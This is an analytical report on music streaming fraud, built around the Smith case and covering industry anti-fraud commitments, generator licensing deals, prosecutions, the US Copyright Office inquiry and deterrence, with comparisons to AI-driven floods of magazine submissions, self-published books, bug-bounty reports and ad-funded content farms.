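| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Major music companies | Sony Music Group, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group |
| Distributors that the majors own | ADA, AWAL, CD Baby, FUGA, The Orchard, Virgin Music Group |
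| Other distributors and music companies | Absolute Label Services, CmdShft, Ditto Music, GoDigital, HYBE, IDOL, InnerCat Music Group, Redeye, Revelator, RouteNote, Secretly Distribution, Symphonic, Too Lost |
| Organisations representing independent companies | IMPALA, Merlin |

Distributors that take part make five commitments:

1. Verify their customers' identities and their rights to the music.
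2. Screen music before release for copyright infringement, misleading information and risks related to AI.
3. Investigate suspicious plays and act against repeat offenders.
4. Share information about fraud where the law allows, so that a banned customer can't simply switch distributors.
5. Keep assessing and improving their anti-fraud systems.

Smith's case suggests the fourth could matter most. If the Manhattan distributor had shared its 2018 warnings, the Florida distributor would have had good reason to doubt his assurances in 2023.

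Screening might also have helped, since a human reviewer could hardly have missed thousands of songs a week from one man. Identity checks would help more against an operator who used a different name at each distributor, because sharing information only helps if the companies can tell they are dealing with the same person.

The agreement's enforcement looks weak. Schlinger (2026), in *Musikindustrie will Streaming Fraud auf Vertriebsebene eindämmen*, describes the measures as voluntary commitments (*Selbstverpflichtungen*). Neither Schlinger nor Houghton mentions an outside auditor or any penalty for a signatory that does nothing. Under the fifth commitment, companies assess their own systems.

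Twenty-four companies and trade bodies backed a voluntary industry code of conduct against stream manipulation in 2019. The Music Network reported that Tim Ingham, of Music Business Worldwide, called the code "toothless" and predicted it would have "zero impact".

A later version, IFPI's *Anti stream manipulation code* (2021), sensibly treated plays from marketing campaigns as legitimate if the campaigns encouraged genuine listening and there was no evidence to the contrary. Signatories also agreed to make "reasonable efforts" to communicate zero tolerance of stream manipulation to their staff and to others. But telling people that fraud is unacceptable does not stop someone who is already hiding it. Spotify and Amazon backed the 2019 code, and Smith used both services in a scheme that lasted until 2024.

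The 2026 commitments are more practical because they describe actions a distributor has to take. The new agreement is narrower, though, in that no streaming service is on the 2026 list, whereas Spotify, Deezer and Amazon all supported the 2019 code. Europa Press' *La industria musical se une para combatir la manipulación de las reproducciones* (2026) explains that IFPI wanted distributors to keep fraudulent content from reaching the services. IFPI's campaign website, Keep Music Sound, nevertheless says that streaming services, content aggregators and distributors must act together.

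Several large distributors have not signed either. Houghton names DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent Believe, SoundOn, UnitedMasters, ONErpm, Stem, LANDR and Amuse. He also writes that anonymous distribution is "officially over", which is premature without DistroKid.

Distributors missing from the list may still have good checks, and some belong to the older Music Fights Fraud Alliance. But an operator who finds the signatories too strict can look for a distributor that has promised less.

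The streaming services are the most likely to enforce the commitments, even though they haven't signed them. Apple and Spotify already charge distributors when they detect enough fake plays, so a distributor that ignores its commitments could still face those charges. A service could go further and refuse deliveries from companies that don't check their customers. That would give distributors a strong reason to keep their commitments, but honest artists at the refused companies would have to find a new distributor.

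### What the generators' deals change

The companies that make music generators could act even earlier, because they can see how many songs each customer makes. The major labels have been negotiating with them mainly over copyright. The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud* reports that Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed music-creation platform with it. All three major labels licensed their music to another company, Klay, the following month.

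Warner also reached an agreement with Suno that November to compensate artists whose work Suno uses to create AI tracks, according to KBC's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026*.

These deals do not cover the whole industry, so one label can license a generator while another sues it for infringement. Sony (2026) filed a new complaint against Udio in July, listing 30,117 recordings that it says Udio copied without permission to train its models. Universal and Sony are also still in court with Suno. Suno and Udio have argued that US law permits this kind of training as fair use.

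A licence for training data determines who gets paid for it, but doesn't stop a customer from making thousands of songs and using bots to stream them. Smith's supplier gave him the rights to every song, and his fraud would have been the same even if the supplier had licensed all its training music.

Restrictions on what customers may do with their songs would be more relevant to fraud. If a generator kept its songs inside its own app, hobbyists could still make music and share it with other users, but they could not easily send 20 songs to every streaming service. This might greatly reduce AI uploads. It would do less to stop a determined fraudster, who could record the songs as they played or use a generator with public code.

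A monthly limit on downloads would have to be very low to make songs expensive. If a $10 subscription allowed 100 downloads a month, an operator who wanted 10,000 songs in a month would need 100 subscriptions. They would cost $1,000, or ten cents a song, which is half the lowest price in Smith's contract. The limit would be more useful for detecting such operators, because the company that runs the generator could look for a hundred accounts with the same payment details.

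A ban on commercial use would be easier to write but harder to enforce. A fraudster would ignore it, as Smith ignored the streaming services' terms against bots. But his false promises to obey those terms became part of the criminal case against him, so a ban could still help prosecutors.

Companies that run music generators also have a commercial reason to avoid strict limits. Customers who want to release their music will pay more for a service that lets them, and a company that restricts downloads may lose them to one that doesn't. Smith's supplier had an even stronger reason because it took a share of his streaming revenue, whereas a company that charges a fixed subscription doesn't earn more when its customers' plays go up.

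### Who benefits from the rules

Many musicians suspect that streaming services tolerate AI music because they profit from it. Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026), a guest column, contrasts Tidal with Spotify and Apple Music, which it accuses of treating people's "not listening" as the problem. The thresholds that keep small artists from earning royalties give this complaint some force. A service that pays nothing for a human musician's 900 plays but is lenient about a popular AI persona will seem to favour AI music over human musicians.

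Spotify defends its approach by arguing that AI use ranges from small production tasks to whole songs, so a simple rule against AI would catch musicians who use it as a tool. This is a good argument against banning all AI music, but it is less persuasive against labelling fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer already labels those tracks and does not label partly AI-generated ones.

The financial complaint depends on what the service pays for the music. Under ordinary pro rata payment, a service that owes rights holders two-thirds of its revenue owes the same total whether people play a human band or an AI one. It gains from AI music only if that music attracts or keeps subscribers.

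The incentive changes if the service owns the music or commissions it cheaply. Suppose a service has a $9,000 pool for recordings and background music gets 10% of the plays, so the owners of that music normally receive $900. If the service replaced it with recordings bought for a one-off fee and could keep the $900, it would profit every time it steered a listener towards them. If its contracts required it to return the money to the pool, other artists would receive it and the service would gain nothing.

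This arrangement would not be streaming fraud, because real people would be listening. But the service would be competing with musicians while controlling how they are recommended and penalised. If it published which recordings it owns or gets at a discount, and how often it recommends them, outsiders could check whether it was favouring those recordings.

Deezer has a different conflict of interest because it sells its AI detector. Patent offices in Europe and the United States published two of its patent applications for the technology in June 2026. Deezer's figures may still be right, and Apple and Tidal have reported similar shares of AI uploads, but Deezer's interpretation of its own figures deserves more caution.

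Universal has licensed its music to AI companies, owns distributors that compete with DistroKid, and supports an agreement that DistroKid has not joined. DistroKid says Universal sued it "to hobble" a competitor. Singh (2025) reported that AI companies sued by labels similarly called those lawsuits attempts to stifle independent competition.

DistroKid also argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated play counts than a distributor would. This is true only if the fake plays are of Universal's own recordings. Fake plays of other recordings take money from Universal and other rights holders. If Universal's share of the royalty pool matched its market share, a scheme that took $1 million from the pool would cost Universal and its artists about $350,000.

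Universal therefore has a stronger interest in stopping schemes like Smith's than in finding fake plays of its own stars. The 2021 French data suggests that the second problem exists but is smaller. The new agreement calls for Universal's distributors to investigate their own customers, but lets them decide how thoroughly to do so.

Stricter checks could also help Universal's distributors by raising costs at cheaper rivals. However, IMPALA and Merlin, which represent independent companies, support the agreement too. Their members also lose money to fraud, and many depend on distributors to defend them when a service wrongly accuses them of fraud.

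## 2024 to 2026: prosecutions, lawsuits and government inquiries

Streaming services and distributors can withhold royalties and close accounts, but they can't send anyone to prison. According to Cooke, Smith is the first person convicted of streaming fraud in the United States and one of the first anywhere. His case shows that prosecutors can use existing fraud law against someone who runs bots, although it took years.

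### From three charges to one

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with three offences, each carrying up to 20 years in prison:

- Wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to get money by deception.
- Conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means agreeing with others to do so.
- Conspiracy to commit money laundering, based on his use of the royalties to pay for more bot accounts.

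Smith pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on $500,000 bail, Music Business Worldwide reported. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. That count carried a maximum of five years in prison, whereas the conspiracy charge in the indictment carried 20, so prosecutors evidently accepted a plea to a less serious conspiracy charge.

The combined maximum of 60 years was never realistic, because federal judges start from advisory guidelines, which in fraud cases depend heavily on the amount of money involved. After the plea, Complex reported an expected range of 46 to 57 months. Judge John G. Koeltl imposed a sentence of 18 months on October 6, 2026, 28 months below the bottom of that range.

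### What the crime was

Wire fraud requires deception, and prosecutors' case for it rested on Smith's invented listeners, his promises to follow the rules and his denials when companies questioned him. None of the charges were for generating songs with AI or releasing hundreds of thousands of them.

The fake plays were also deceptive, because each one was a false entry in the data that decided who got paid. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment accuses Smith of causing the services to "falsely report billions of streams" that he knew came from bots.

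The dates also show that AI was not essential to the offence. Prosecutors say the conspiracy began in about 2017, but Smith did not start faking plays of AI songs until October 2018. He would have faced the same charges if he had kept using human-made music, and releasing the AI songs without faking plays would not have been fraud.

AI did matter to one of the lies. In April 2023 a representative for Smith told the MLC that his works were "human-authored". Besides explaining the size of his catalogue, this claim may have affected his right to royalties. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a song composed entirely by software might not qualify for songwriting royalties even if people chose to play it. Prosecutors listed the statement among Smith's lies but did not argue that the royalties were undeserved for this reason.

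Wire fraud also requires intent, which protects artists who pay for promotion without knowing that it uses bots. In 2019, Smith claimed to be one of these artists and blamed promotion companies. His own emails disproved this, since he had written to a co-conspirator, "I can't run the bots without content." Against a more careful fraudster, prosecutors would have to rely on payment records and computer logs, which would make intent harder to prove.

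By the same reasoning, Vulfpeck would have been hard to prosecute for its silent album, because the band told everyone what it was doing and the accounts belonged to real fans. A click farm is much closer to Smith's scheme, even though people play the songs by hand. One of Smith's distributors banned artificial plays created "by human or non-human means", so a customer who accepted those terms and then hired a click farm would also have made a false promise.

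Copyright law would have been little use against Smith because he owned his songs. It is more useful against a type of fraud that Soni and colleagues discussed, in which people upload famous artists' recordings and claim them as their own. In those cases, the copyright owner has a case even if every listener is real.

Smith's guilty plea leaves some legal questions open because no court had to rule on them at trial. Another defendant could argue that the accounts were paid for and that breaking a service's terms is a contract dispute rather than a crime. That argument would be weak for anyone who used invented names and lied for years, but stronger for someone who opened a few accounts under their own name and left software playing their own album.

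The government's language has blurred the distinction between the fraud and the technology. The indictment attributed the songs to "artificial intelligence", as did Jay Clayton, then US attorney in Manhattan, when he announced the plea in March 2026. By October, Jamie McDonald was US attorney, and the US Department of Justice's announcement called the case the first criminal charge for "Super-Intelligence Assisted Music Streaming Fraud".

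The facts of the case had not changed in those seven months. McDonald also promised to protect the public from people who "use super intelligence for fraud", which could give the impression that the technology made Smith's conduct illegal. He accused Smith of replacing creativity with "fake songs", but only the listeners were fake, and the songs were real recordings that Smith was free to release.

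### Did musicians lose anything?

Smith's lawyers asked the judge for a sentence without prison. Cooke reports that they argued the scheme "didn't really impact on any artists or songwriters" and that the "enormous media attention" was already deterring others. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed both claims.

Pro rata payment gives a direct test of the first argument. Honest tracks together lose exactly what the fraudster collects, so each one loses its share of real plays multiplied by the fraudster's income. Here is what that means for the $8.09 million Smith had to forfeit, assuming that a rights holder had the same share of real plays on every affected service throughout the scheme:

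| Share of real plays | Total loss, 2017 to 2024 |
|---|---|
| One in a million | $8 |
| One in 10,000 | $809 |
| 1% | $80,900 |
| 35% | $2.8 million |

The real losses were slightly smaller, because Smith's subscription fees went into the same pools. If all $1.3 million on his debit cards went to subscriptions, and the services paid two-thirds of that into the pools, he put back about $870,000, which would reduce each figure by about 11%.

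The defence was right that most individual musicians would not have noticed their losses. An artist with one in every million plays on Spotify generated about $10,000 there in 2024 alone, and Smith's whole scheme cost an artist of that size about $8. But these small losses add up to the millions that Smith collected, so the argument does not show that the total harm was small. A large music company could have lost more than $2 million.

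Small losses also make this kind of fraud easier to continue, since no victim has much reason to investigate. The losses grow with the number of fraudsters. If 100 operators each collected as much as Smith, the artist with one in every million plays would lose about $800.

The lawyers' second argument depends on what people learn from the publicity. A prison sentence might discourage someone from copying Smith, but hearing that he had collected $8 million and avoided prison could encourage them, even if he had to give the money back.

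The Music Fights Fraud Alliance similarly told the court in a submission that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" made people more likely to commit streaming fraud. The Alliance's members lose money to fraud or have to police it, so they had an interest in a severe sentence. But people probably did see little legal risk, because no US court had ever convicted a streaming fraudster.

Prosecutors wanted Smith to serve close to four years in prison. One of them, Nicholas Chiuchiolo, stressed how long the fraud had lasted and said that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong". Koeltl also emphasised the fraud's length and called it "extremely serious", but he gave Smith well under half the time that prosecutors had requested.

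The forfeiture may be the harder part of the punishment to enforce. Smith told the court that he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million, which suggests that he no longer has all of it. If he paid $100,000 a year, he would need about 81 years. The indictment allows the government to take other property if he has spent the proceeds or mixed them with other money.

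The indictment asked for forfeiture to the United States, so any money the government recovers won't go to artists and songwriters without a further step.

### An earlier conviction in Denmark

In March 2024, before US prosecutors had charged Smith, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in prison for using bots to raise the play counts of 689 tracks. Music Business Worldwide reports that the services included Apple Music, Spotify and YouSee Musik. In February 2025 the Western High Court of Denmark increased the sentence to 24 months after finding more extensive fraud than the first trial had proved.

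| | Smith | Danish case |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | Data fraud and copyright infringement |
| How the court reached a conviction | Guilty plea | Finding of guilt, followed by an appeal |
| Tracks | Hundreds of thousands | 689 |
| Use of AI to make the music | Yes, from October 2018 | None reported |
| Final sentence | 18 months | 24 months |

The copyright conviction suggests that at least some of the Danish man's music copied existing work. His case therefore fits the pattern of the older schemes, in which the operator got songs from elsewhere and generated the plays himself. It is also good evidence that courts can punish streaming fraud without a special law on AI.

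The Danish man received the longer sentence despite having far fewer tracks. Having many tracks helps a fraudster hide, but the harm depends on how much money the fake plays take from the pool. Smith also pleaded guilty, which usually reduces a sentence somewhat, and sentencing practices differ between the two countries.

AI let Smith spread his plays over many more tracks. Over 689 tracks, his average of 65 million plays a month would have come to about 94,000 per track, which would have been hard to hide for years.

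The Danish case is also a firmer precedent than the American one in one respect. Danish courts examined the evidence and a higher court reviewed the result, while US prosecutors never had to prove their case to a jury because Smith pleaded guilty.

### Civil lawsuits

A civil case requires less proof than a criminal one, and a company can bring one without persuading the police or a prosecutor to investigate. Cooke notes that regulators and industry groups have taken legal action against businesses that sell fake plays.

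These sellers are attractive targets, partly because they have to advertise and so are easier to find than someone who runs bots in private. A single successful case can cut off plays for thousands of customers. A seller's order records might also help innocent musicians by showing who bought plays for their songs, whether a stranger or a rival trying to get the songs removed.

But this approach would have done little to stop Smith, who ran his own bots and mostly used them on music he owned. A seller that loses in one country may also reopen in another under a new name, and its customers can buy from someone else in the meantime.

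Universal has sued DistroKid, seeking to hold the distributor responsible for what its customers upload. DistroKid has asked the court to dismiss the case. A ruling against DistroKid could push other distributors to check their customers more carefully, but it could also lead them to remove more legitimate music.

A musician who suspects a streaming service of tolerating bots would have a harder case to prove. They would need to show that fake plays occurred, that the service knew or should have known about them, and how much money those plays diverted, but the service holds nearly all the evidence. Most individuals also lose too little to justify suing. Even a scheme as large as Smith's cost an artist with one in every million plays only $8.

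Musicians could solve the second problem by suing together. If a court then ordered the service to disclose its records, the musicians could learn how many suspicious plays it had found and how long it kept paying for them. These figures would be useful evidence whoever won, because nobody outside the services can currently check them.

Prosecutors described the services in Smith's case as targets of his deception. A service could use the same description in its defence, at least for the period before it had good reason to suspect him. Its position would be weaker if it had identified the accounts as fake and kept taking their subscription fees.

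On April 22, 2026, the Texas attorney general announced a payola inquiry into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General's investigation into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music* (2026). Payola is the practice of taking money to promote music without telling listeners. It can distort which songs become popular, but the listeners are real, so the investigation may reveal nothing about bots.

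### The Copyright Office inquiry

On October 7, 2026, the day after Smith's sentencing, the US Copyright Office published a notice asking for evidence about streaming fraud. *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud* (Houghton, 2026) calls the Smith case the catalyst. The sentencing came too late to be the catalyst, because the Office lists a letter on the subject from Representative Fitzgerald dated May 21. Smith's guilty plea, two months before that letter, could have played a part.

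The office asks how common streaming fraud is, what contributes to it, and how well current methods prevent it. Its questions cover bots, click farms, hijacked accounts and manipulated playlists. Houghton adds that the office wants evidence on exactly how the fraud relates to AI-generated music.

The answers to that question could be the most useful new information. Deezer's figures suggest that most fake plays are of music that is not fully AI-generated, but Deezer is a small service and its figures depend on its own detectors. If Spotify or YouTube Music gave the office a similar breakdown, it would be much easier to tell whether restrictions on AI music could reduce fraud substantially.

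The office also wants to know about possible solutions, including new laws. Houghton mentions two ideas, recovering stolen royalties and permanently banning offenders.

Repaying recovered royalties accurately would be difficult because each service would have to recalculate its past royalty pools for every month and country. Many musicians would then receive a few dollars or less, which may be below their distributor's minimum withdrawal. Adding the recovered money to the current pool would be far simpler, but it would pay the musicians who are popular now instead of those who lost the money.

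Permanent bans would require good evidence, such as a criminal conviction or an admission. A high score from a service's fraud detector would not be enough, because bots' playlists sometimes include innocent artists' songs.

A new criminal offence of streaming fraud might add less than it seems, because Smith's conduct was already illegal and he faced long maximum sentences. A specific offence would help most with people who run bots under their real names, since prosecutors may struggle to identify a lie in those cases. It could also clarify what fans and artists are allowed to do, if legislators could distinguish organised fan campaigns from click farms.

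The government had already acknowledged streaming fraud as a serious criminal enterprise when it charged Smith in 2024, though Houghton writes that it is now "formally acknowledging" this. The Copyright Office's notice only collects information, and any new law would have to come from Congress.

The U.S. Copyright Office originally set deadlines of November 23 for comments and December 21 for replies. It announced an extension on November 5, according to the list of recent notices in its *eCO Updates Effective January 5* (2026), so the November 23 deadline no longer applies. The reply deadline has presumably moved too.

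A recent inquiry gives some reason to expect little immediate change. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* describes a similar request from Congress about the organisations that collect royalties for public performances. That inquiry attracted more than 5,000 comments and ended with a letter to Congress that made no new policy recommendations. Even if the streaming inquiry ends the same way, the comments could disclose figures that the companies have so far kept private.

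### Whether a few convictions can deter

A punishment discourages fraud only if people think it could happen to them. Suppose an operator expects to earn G and has a probability p of being convicted. Conviction means giving back all the money and spending m months in prison, and the operator would pay v to avoid each month. The expected result, ignoring the costs of running the scheme, is:

(1 − p) × G − p × m × v

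The table uses an operator who expects to earn $1 million and would pay $20,000 to avoid each month in prison. It compares Smith's sentence with 46 months, the bottom of his expected range:

| Chance of conviction | Expected result with 18 months | Expected result with 46 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $986,400 | $980,800 |
| 10% | $864,000 | $808,000 |
| 50% | $320,000 | $40,000 |
| 75% | −$20,000 | −$440,000 |

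The dispute over whether Smith should serve 18 months or four years matters much less for deterrence than whether the next operator expects to be caught. If the chance of conviction is 1%, the longer sentence lowers an operator's expected profit by less than 1%, but at 50% it removes most of the remaining profit.

Nobody knows the chance of conviction, but it must be very low. If 1,000 people worldwide had run bots for profit, the two people convicted, one in the United States and one in Denmark, would be 0.2% of them.

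The calculation probably understates the effect on someone with a career and a family, who might give up almost any sum to stay out of prison. Smith's conviction could also raise the perceived risk of punishment more than the actual risk. Many musicians who buy plays may have thought they were only breaking a website's rules, and they now know that a version of it can lead to prison. That effect will fade if years pass without another case.

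Delay weakens the threat further. A distributor first warned Smith in March 2018, but prosecutors charged him six and a half years later, and he was sentenced two years after that. He collected royalties for most of that time. An operator who expects to enjoy the money for years may not worry much about eventual punishment.

Smith was also unusually easy to prosecute. He lived in North Carolina, moved money through an American bank, used a Manhattan distributor and a Manhattan card company, and described the fraud in emails. An operator abroad could avoid most of this. American prosecutors could still bring charges if the scheme used American companies, but they would need a foreign government to arrest and hand over the suspect.

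Denmark's case shows that other countries can bring their own prosecutions, but they have less reason to when nearly all the victims live elsewhere and each has lost only a few dollars.

Prosecutors might deter more people by charging businesses that knowingly help with the fraud, as they allege the head of Smith's AI supplier did. A company that supplies songs to many customers has more to lose than an anonymous bot operator, and it usually has an office and a bank account that authorities can find. But prosecutors can use this approach only against suppliers that know about the fraud, and most companies that sell AI music tools don't know what a particular customer will do with the songs.

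Operators whom prosecutors can't reach still have to collect their royalties, usually through a distributor. If a distributor held new customers' royalties for three months, a fraudster earning $110,000 a month, as Smith was in 2019, would always have about $330,000 at risk. The distributor could keep that money without an arrest or an extradition. Honest newcomers would also wait three months for their money, and they would need a fair way to challenge a distributor's decision to keep it.

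## What music fraud suggests about misuse of generative models for profit

A distributor can withhold a fraudster's royalties because the fraudster usually has no other way to collect them. Magazines, online bookshops, software projects and advertisers have similar power because they also pay strangers for work they receive online. AI-generated material has caused trouble or worry for all of them, so their experience helps show whether music fraud is a special case.

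The general claim is that cheap AI-generated content encourages abuse wherever a system pays per item or per click and checking an item costs more than submitting one.

### When abuse pays

A fake item is worth producing if:

Chance of payment × payment > cost of generation + cost of passing checks + expected penalty

Generative AI mainly makes content cheaper to produce. It can also make checks easier to pass, if they only test whether a text is fluent or a song sounds finished. Better AI also makes an item more likely to earn money, although one that is worth paying for may no longer count as abuse.

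If Smith's scheme used 200,000 songs, the $8.09 million he forfeited comes to roughly $40 a song. The AI company's 15% share would have been about $6 of that, and the $1.3 million he put on debit cards for bot accounts another $6.50. That would have left about $28 a song to cover his other costs and the risk of getting caught. If he had paid musicians $50 a track instead, he would have lost money.

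The inequality leaves out the payer's own costs, but they limit what the payer can do about abuse. If checking one item costs k and a share v of the items are good, the payer spends an average of k / v for each good item it finds. That is about 1.11k when nine items in ten are good, and 10k when only one in ten is.

### Stories and books

Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023), or $120 to $2,640 per story. On February 20, 2023, the magazine stopped accepting submissions because it was receiving so many machine-written stories. By noon that day, its editor, Neil Clarke, had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 written by machines, he said in an interview (WDIY, *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories*, 2023).

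Clarke was already dealing with spam before chatbots became popular. In a blog post that Fortune (2023) quotes, he described a spike in plagiarism towards the end of 2022, after which AI gave people a new tool for what he called a "side hustle".

Submitting these stories was probably a very bad way to make money. Clarke evidently could recognise hundreds of them, and he banned the people who sent them, so their chance of being paid must have been close to zero. But the senders thought they had a better chance, and websites promoted writing to them as a way to make money. A magazine can therefore receive a large number of such submissions even when nobody earns anything from them. Smith, by contrast, tested his method and could see the royalties arriving.

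Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes Clarke's objections to two defences. He considered AI detectors unreliable, and he thought that charging for submissions would exclude too many legitimate authors. The second objection is strong because magazines reject most honest work too. If a magazine charged $3 per submission and accepted one story in 100, authors would together pay $300 in fees for each story it bought, while the author of an accepted 4,000-word story would earn $480.

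Closing submissions stopped the flood, but it also shut out the writers of the 700 legitimate stories. Clarke had learned from other editors that the problem was worse at well-known magazines that were always open than at those with limited submission periods or lower pay. He thought this was because websites promoting paid writing focused more on magazines that were always open. A short submission period may therefore make a magazine a less convenient target, even if it doesn't help identify AI stories.

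Amazon limited volume instead. In September 2023, its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lowered its limit on new titles to three a day per user. Amazon would not say what the earlier limit was, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. Publishers could ask for exemptions. ALLi, an association of self-published authors, reported that the limit also covered journals and other books with little text.

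Amazon pays authors a royalty when somebody buys a book, so uploading thousands of books earns nothing by itself. An operator still has to mislead real customers or create fake ones. This may help explain why Amazon said, in an announcement covered by Publishers Weekly, that it had not "seen a spike in our publishing numbers". Amazon described the limit as protection against abuse, so the lack of a spike can't show that the limit worked.

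A limit of three books a day still allows 1,095 a year, far more than almost any author writes. Amazon can apply such a high limit without deciding who used AI, and hardly any honest author will notice it. Smith's contract provided between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. Under a limit of three tracks a day, he would have needed between 11 and 111 distributor accounts to upload them all. He had already opened thousands of listener accounts, so this would have been little more than a nuisance unless the distributor checked identities.

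The Authors Guild (2023) reported that Amazon had also begun requiring people to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations. A similar rule at a software project later failed quickly.

### Bug reports

Many companies and software projects have run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now offers the general public between $250 and $10,000 for a flaw in its own systems (GitHub, 2026). Google's programme for its open-source software paid from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

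The table shows the chance of acceptance a submitter needs to break even, ignoring penalties. It assumes, for illustration, that an honest attempt takes $200 worth of work and an AI-generated one takes $1.

| Payment | Amount | Chance needed at $200 | Chance needed at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's minimum | $100 | Cannot break even | 1% |
| GitHub, low severity | $250 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Clarkesworld, 4,000 words | $480 | 42% | 0.2% |
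| GitHub, critical severity | $10,000 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Google's maximum | $31,337 | 0.6% | 0.003% |

If each try costs $1, someone who knows nothing about security can afford to be wrong hundreds of times. This is roughly what happened to curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, which received a great many AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws during 2025 and early 2026.

LWN describes several defences tried by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

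The false reports then nearly disappeared, but it is unclear how much the decision contributed. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, Stenberg thought it was too early to judge. By April he was reporting in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false reports were no longer a problem and that most submissions were very good, though nearly all involved AI. When someone on social media asked what curl had done, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

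Developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. This supports his explanation, because curl's decision to stop paying could not have improved the reports other projects received. But Google was still paying in autumn 2026, when better tools were widely available, and it said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions it received were invalid. It suspended the programme on October 1 until 2027. The difference between Google's experience and curl's is weak evidence that rewards still attract bad reports, since the two also have different software and reporters.

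In an earlier post, GitHub said it had seen a sharp increase in bug reports that failed to demonstrate a real security problem. It kept paying for reports, but from July 27, 2026, it cut its public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers with a record of good findings can join an invitation-only programme that pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw.

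Newcomers without a track record get up to four initial submissions. This limit matters more than the lower rewards. Suppose an automated report costs $1 and has a 1% chance of earning $250. A thousand reports would make an average profit of $1,500, while four would make $6. An honest newcomer with one real flaw to report loses very little. As with upload limits, though, the defence depends on how hard it is to open another account.

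### When good submissions are the problem

Removing the money and the false reports did not save curl much work. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that curl had been receiving about ten new reports a day. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds submitted in the previous few months had involved AI. The reports were typically accurate, but AI models were still bad at judging whether a bug was a security flaw.

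Even a report that a project asked for can take a lot of checking. After curl joined a scanning service run by Anthropic, it received one automated email on November 5 listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of which the service rated as low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. When Stenberg described the email almost two weeks later in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the project had not yet analysed the ordinary bugs. Stenberg suspected that other people would have found and reported the same problems if Anthropic had not.

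Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, which lets more people help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before a fix is ready. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

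Donald Knuth's experience shows even more clearly that people can send more submissions than a recipient can handle without abusing the system. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) describes how Knuth, a computer scientist, has traditionally credited $2.56 to the first person to find an error in some of his books. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after November 25 until he had updated the list of known errors for the book concerned. AI was helping readers find errors faster than he could verify them, and most of the recent reports repeated errors he already had.

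Nobody is likely to make a living from $2.56 rewards, and most of the reported errors were real. Knuth's problem is the work of checking each submission, which is the same even when the submission is honest. Publishing a list of known errors should help because readers can check it before they write to him.

Some programmes have concluded that they are paying for the wrong thing. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies fund, paused new submissions in spring 2026. It had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% supporting repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne, the platform behind the programme, on how the balance between finding and fixing flaws is changing. If AI makes flaws easy to find, it makes sense to spend more of the money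 on fixing them.

Streaming services already have far more songs than anyone can hear, and better generators will add songs that some people enjoy. Those songs may compete with human musicians' work for plays, but rules against fake listening won't reduce how many are made.

### Websites that earn from advertising

Content sites are closer to music fraud because they earn money from attention as well as from producing something. Automated systems place adverts on them, and an operator can use AI to fill a site with articles for almost nothing.

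NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026. It defines these as sites that publish a substantial amount of AI-generated material without clearly disclosing it and that appear to be written by human journalists. In mid-2023 it had counted 217 sites, according to MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers*.

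NewsGuard says the total more than doubled in a year and is now growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. If half of the 3,006 were new that year, the average was about 125 a month, so the pace must have increased recently. Some of that increase could come from better detection, because NewsGuard now works with Pangram Labs, whose software finds likely AI text before analysts review it.

Well-known brands are often among the companies paying for the adverts. One of the sites falsely claimed that Coca-Cola, which did not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the event. The story carried adverts from Expedia, AT&T and several other companies. NewsGuard had previously found adverts from 141 major brands on such sites over two months.

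Advertisers can use NewsGuard's list to avoid bidding for space on a site. This leaves the site online but takes away its income, much as a streaming service can leave a track up and refuse to pay for its plays. The law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) argues for separating access from payment more generally in music, so that anyone can distribute a song without every upload automatically qualifying for royalties and recommendations.

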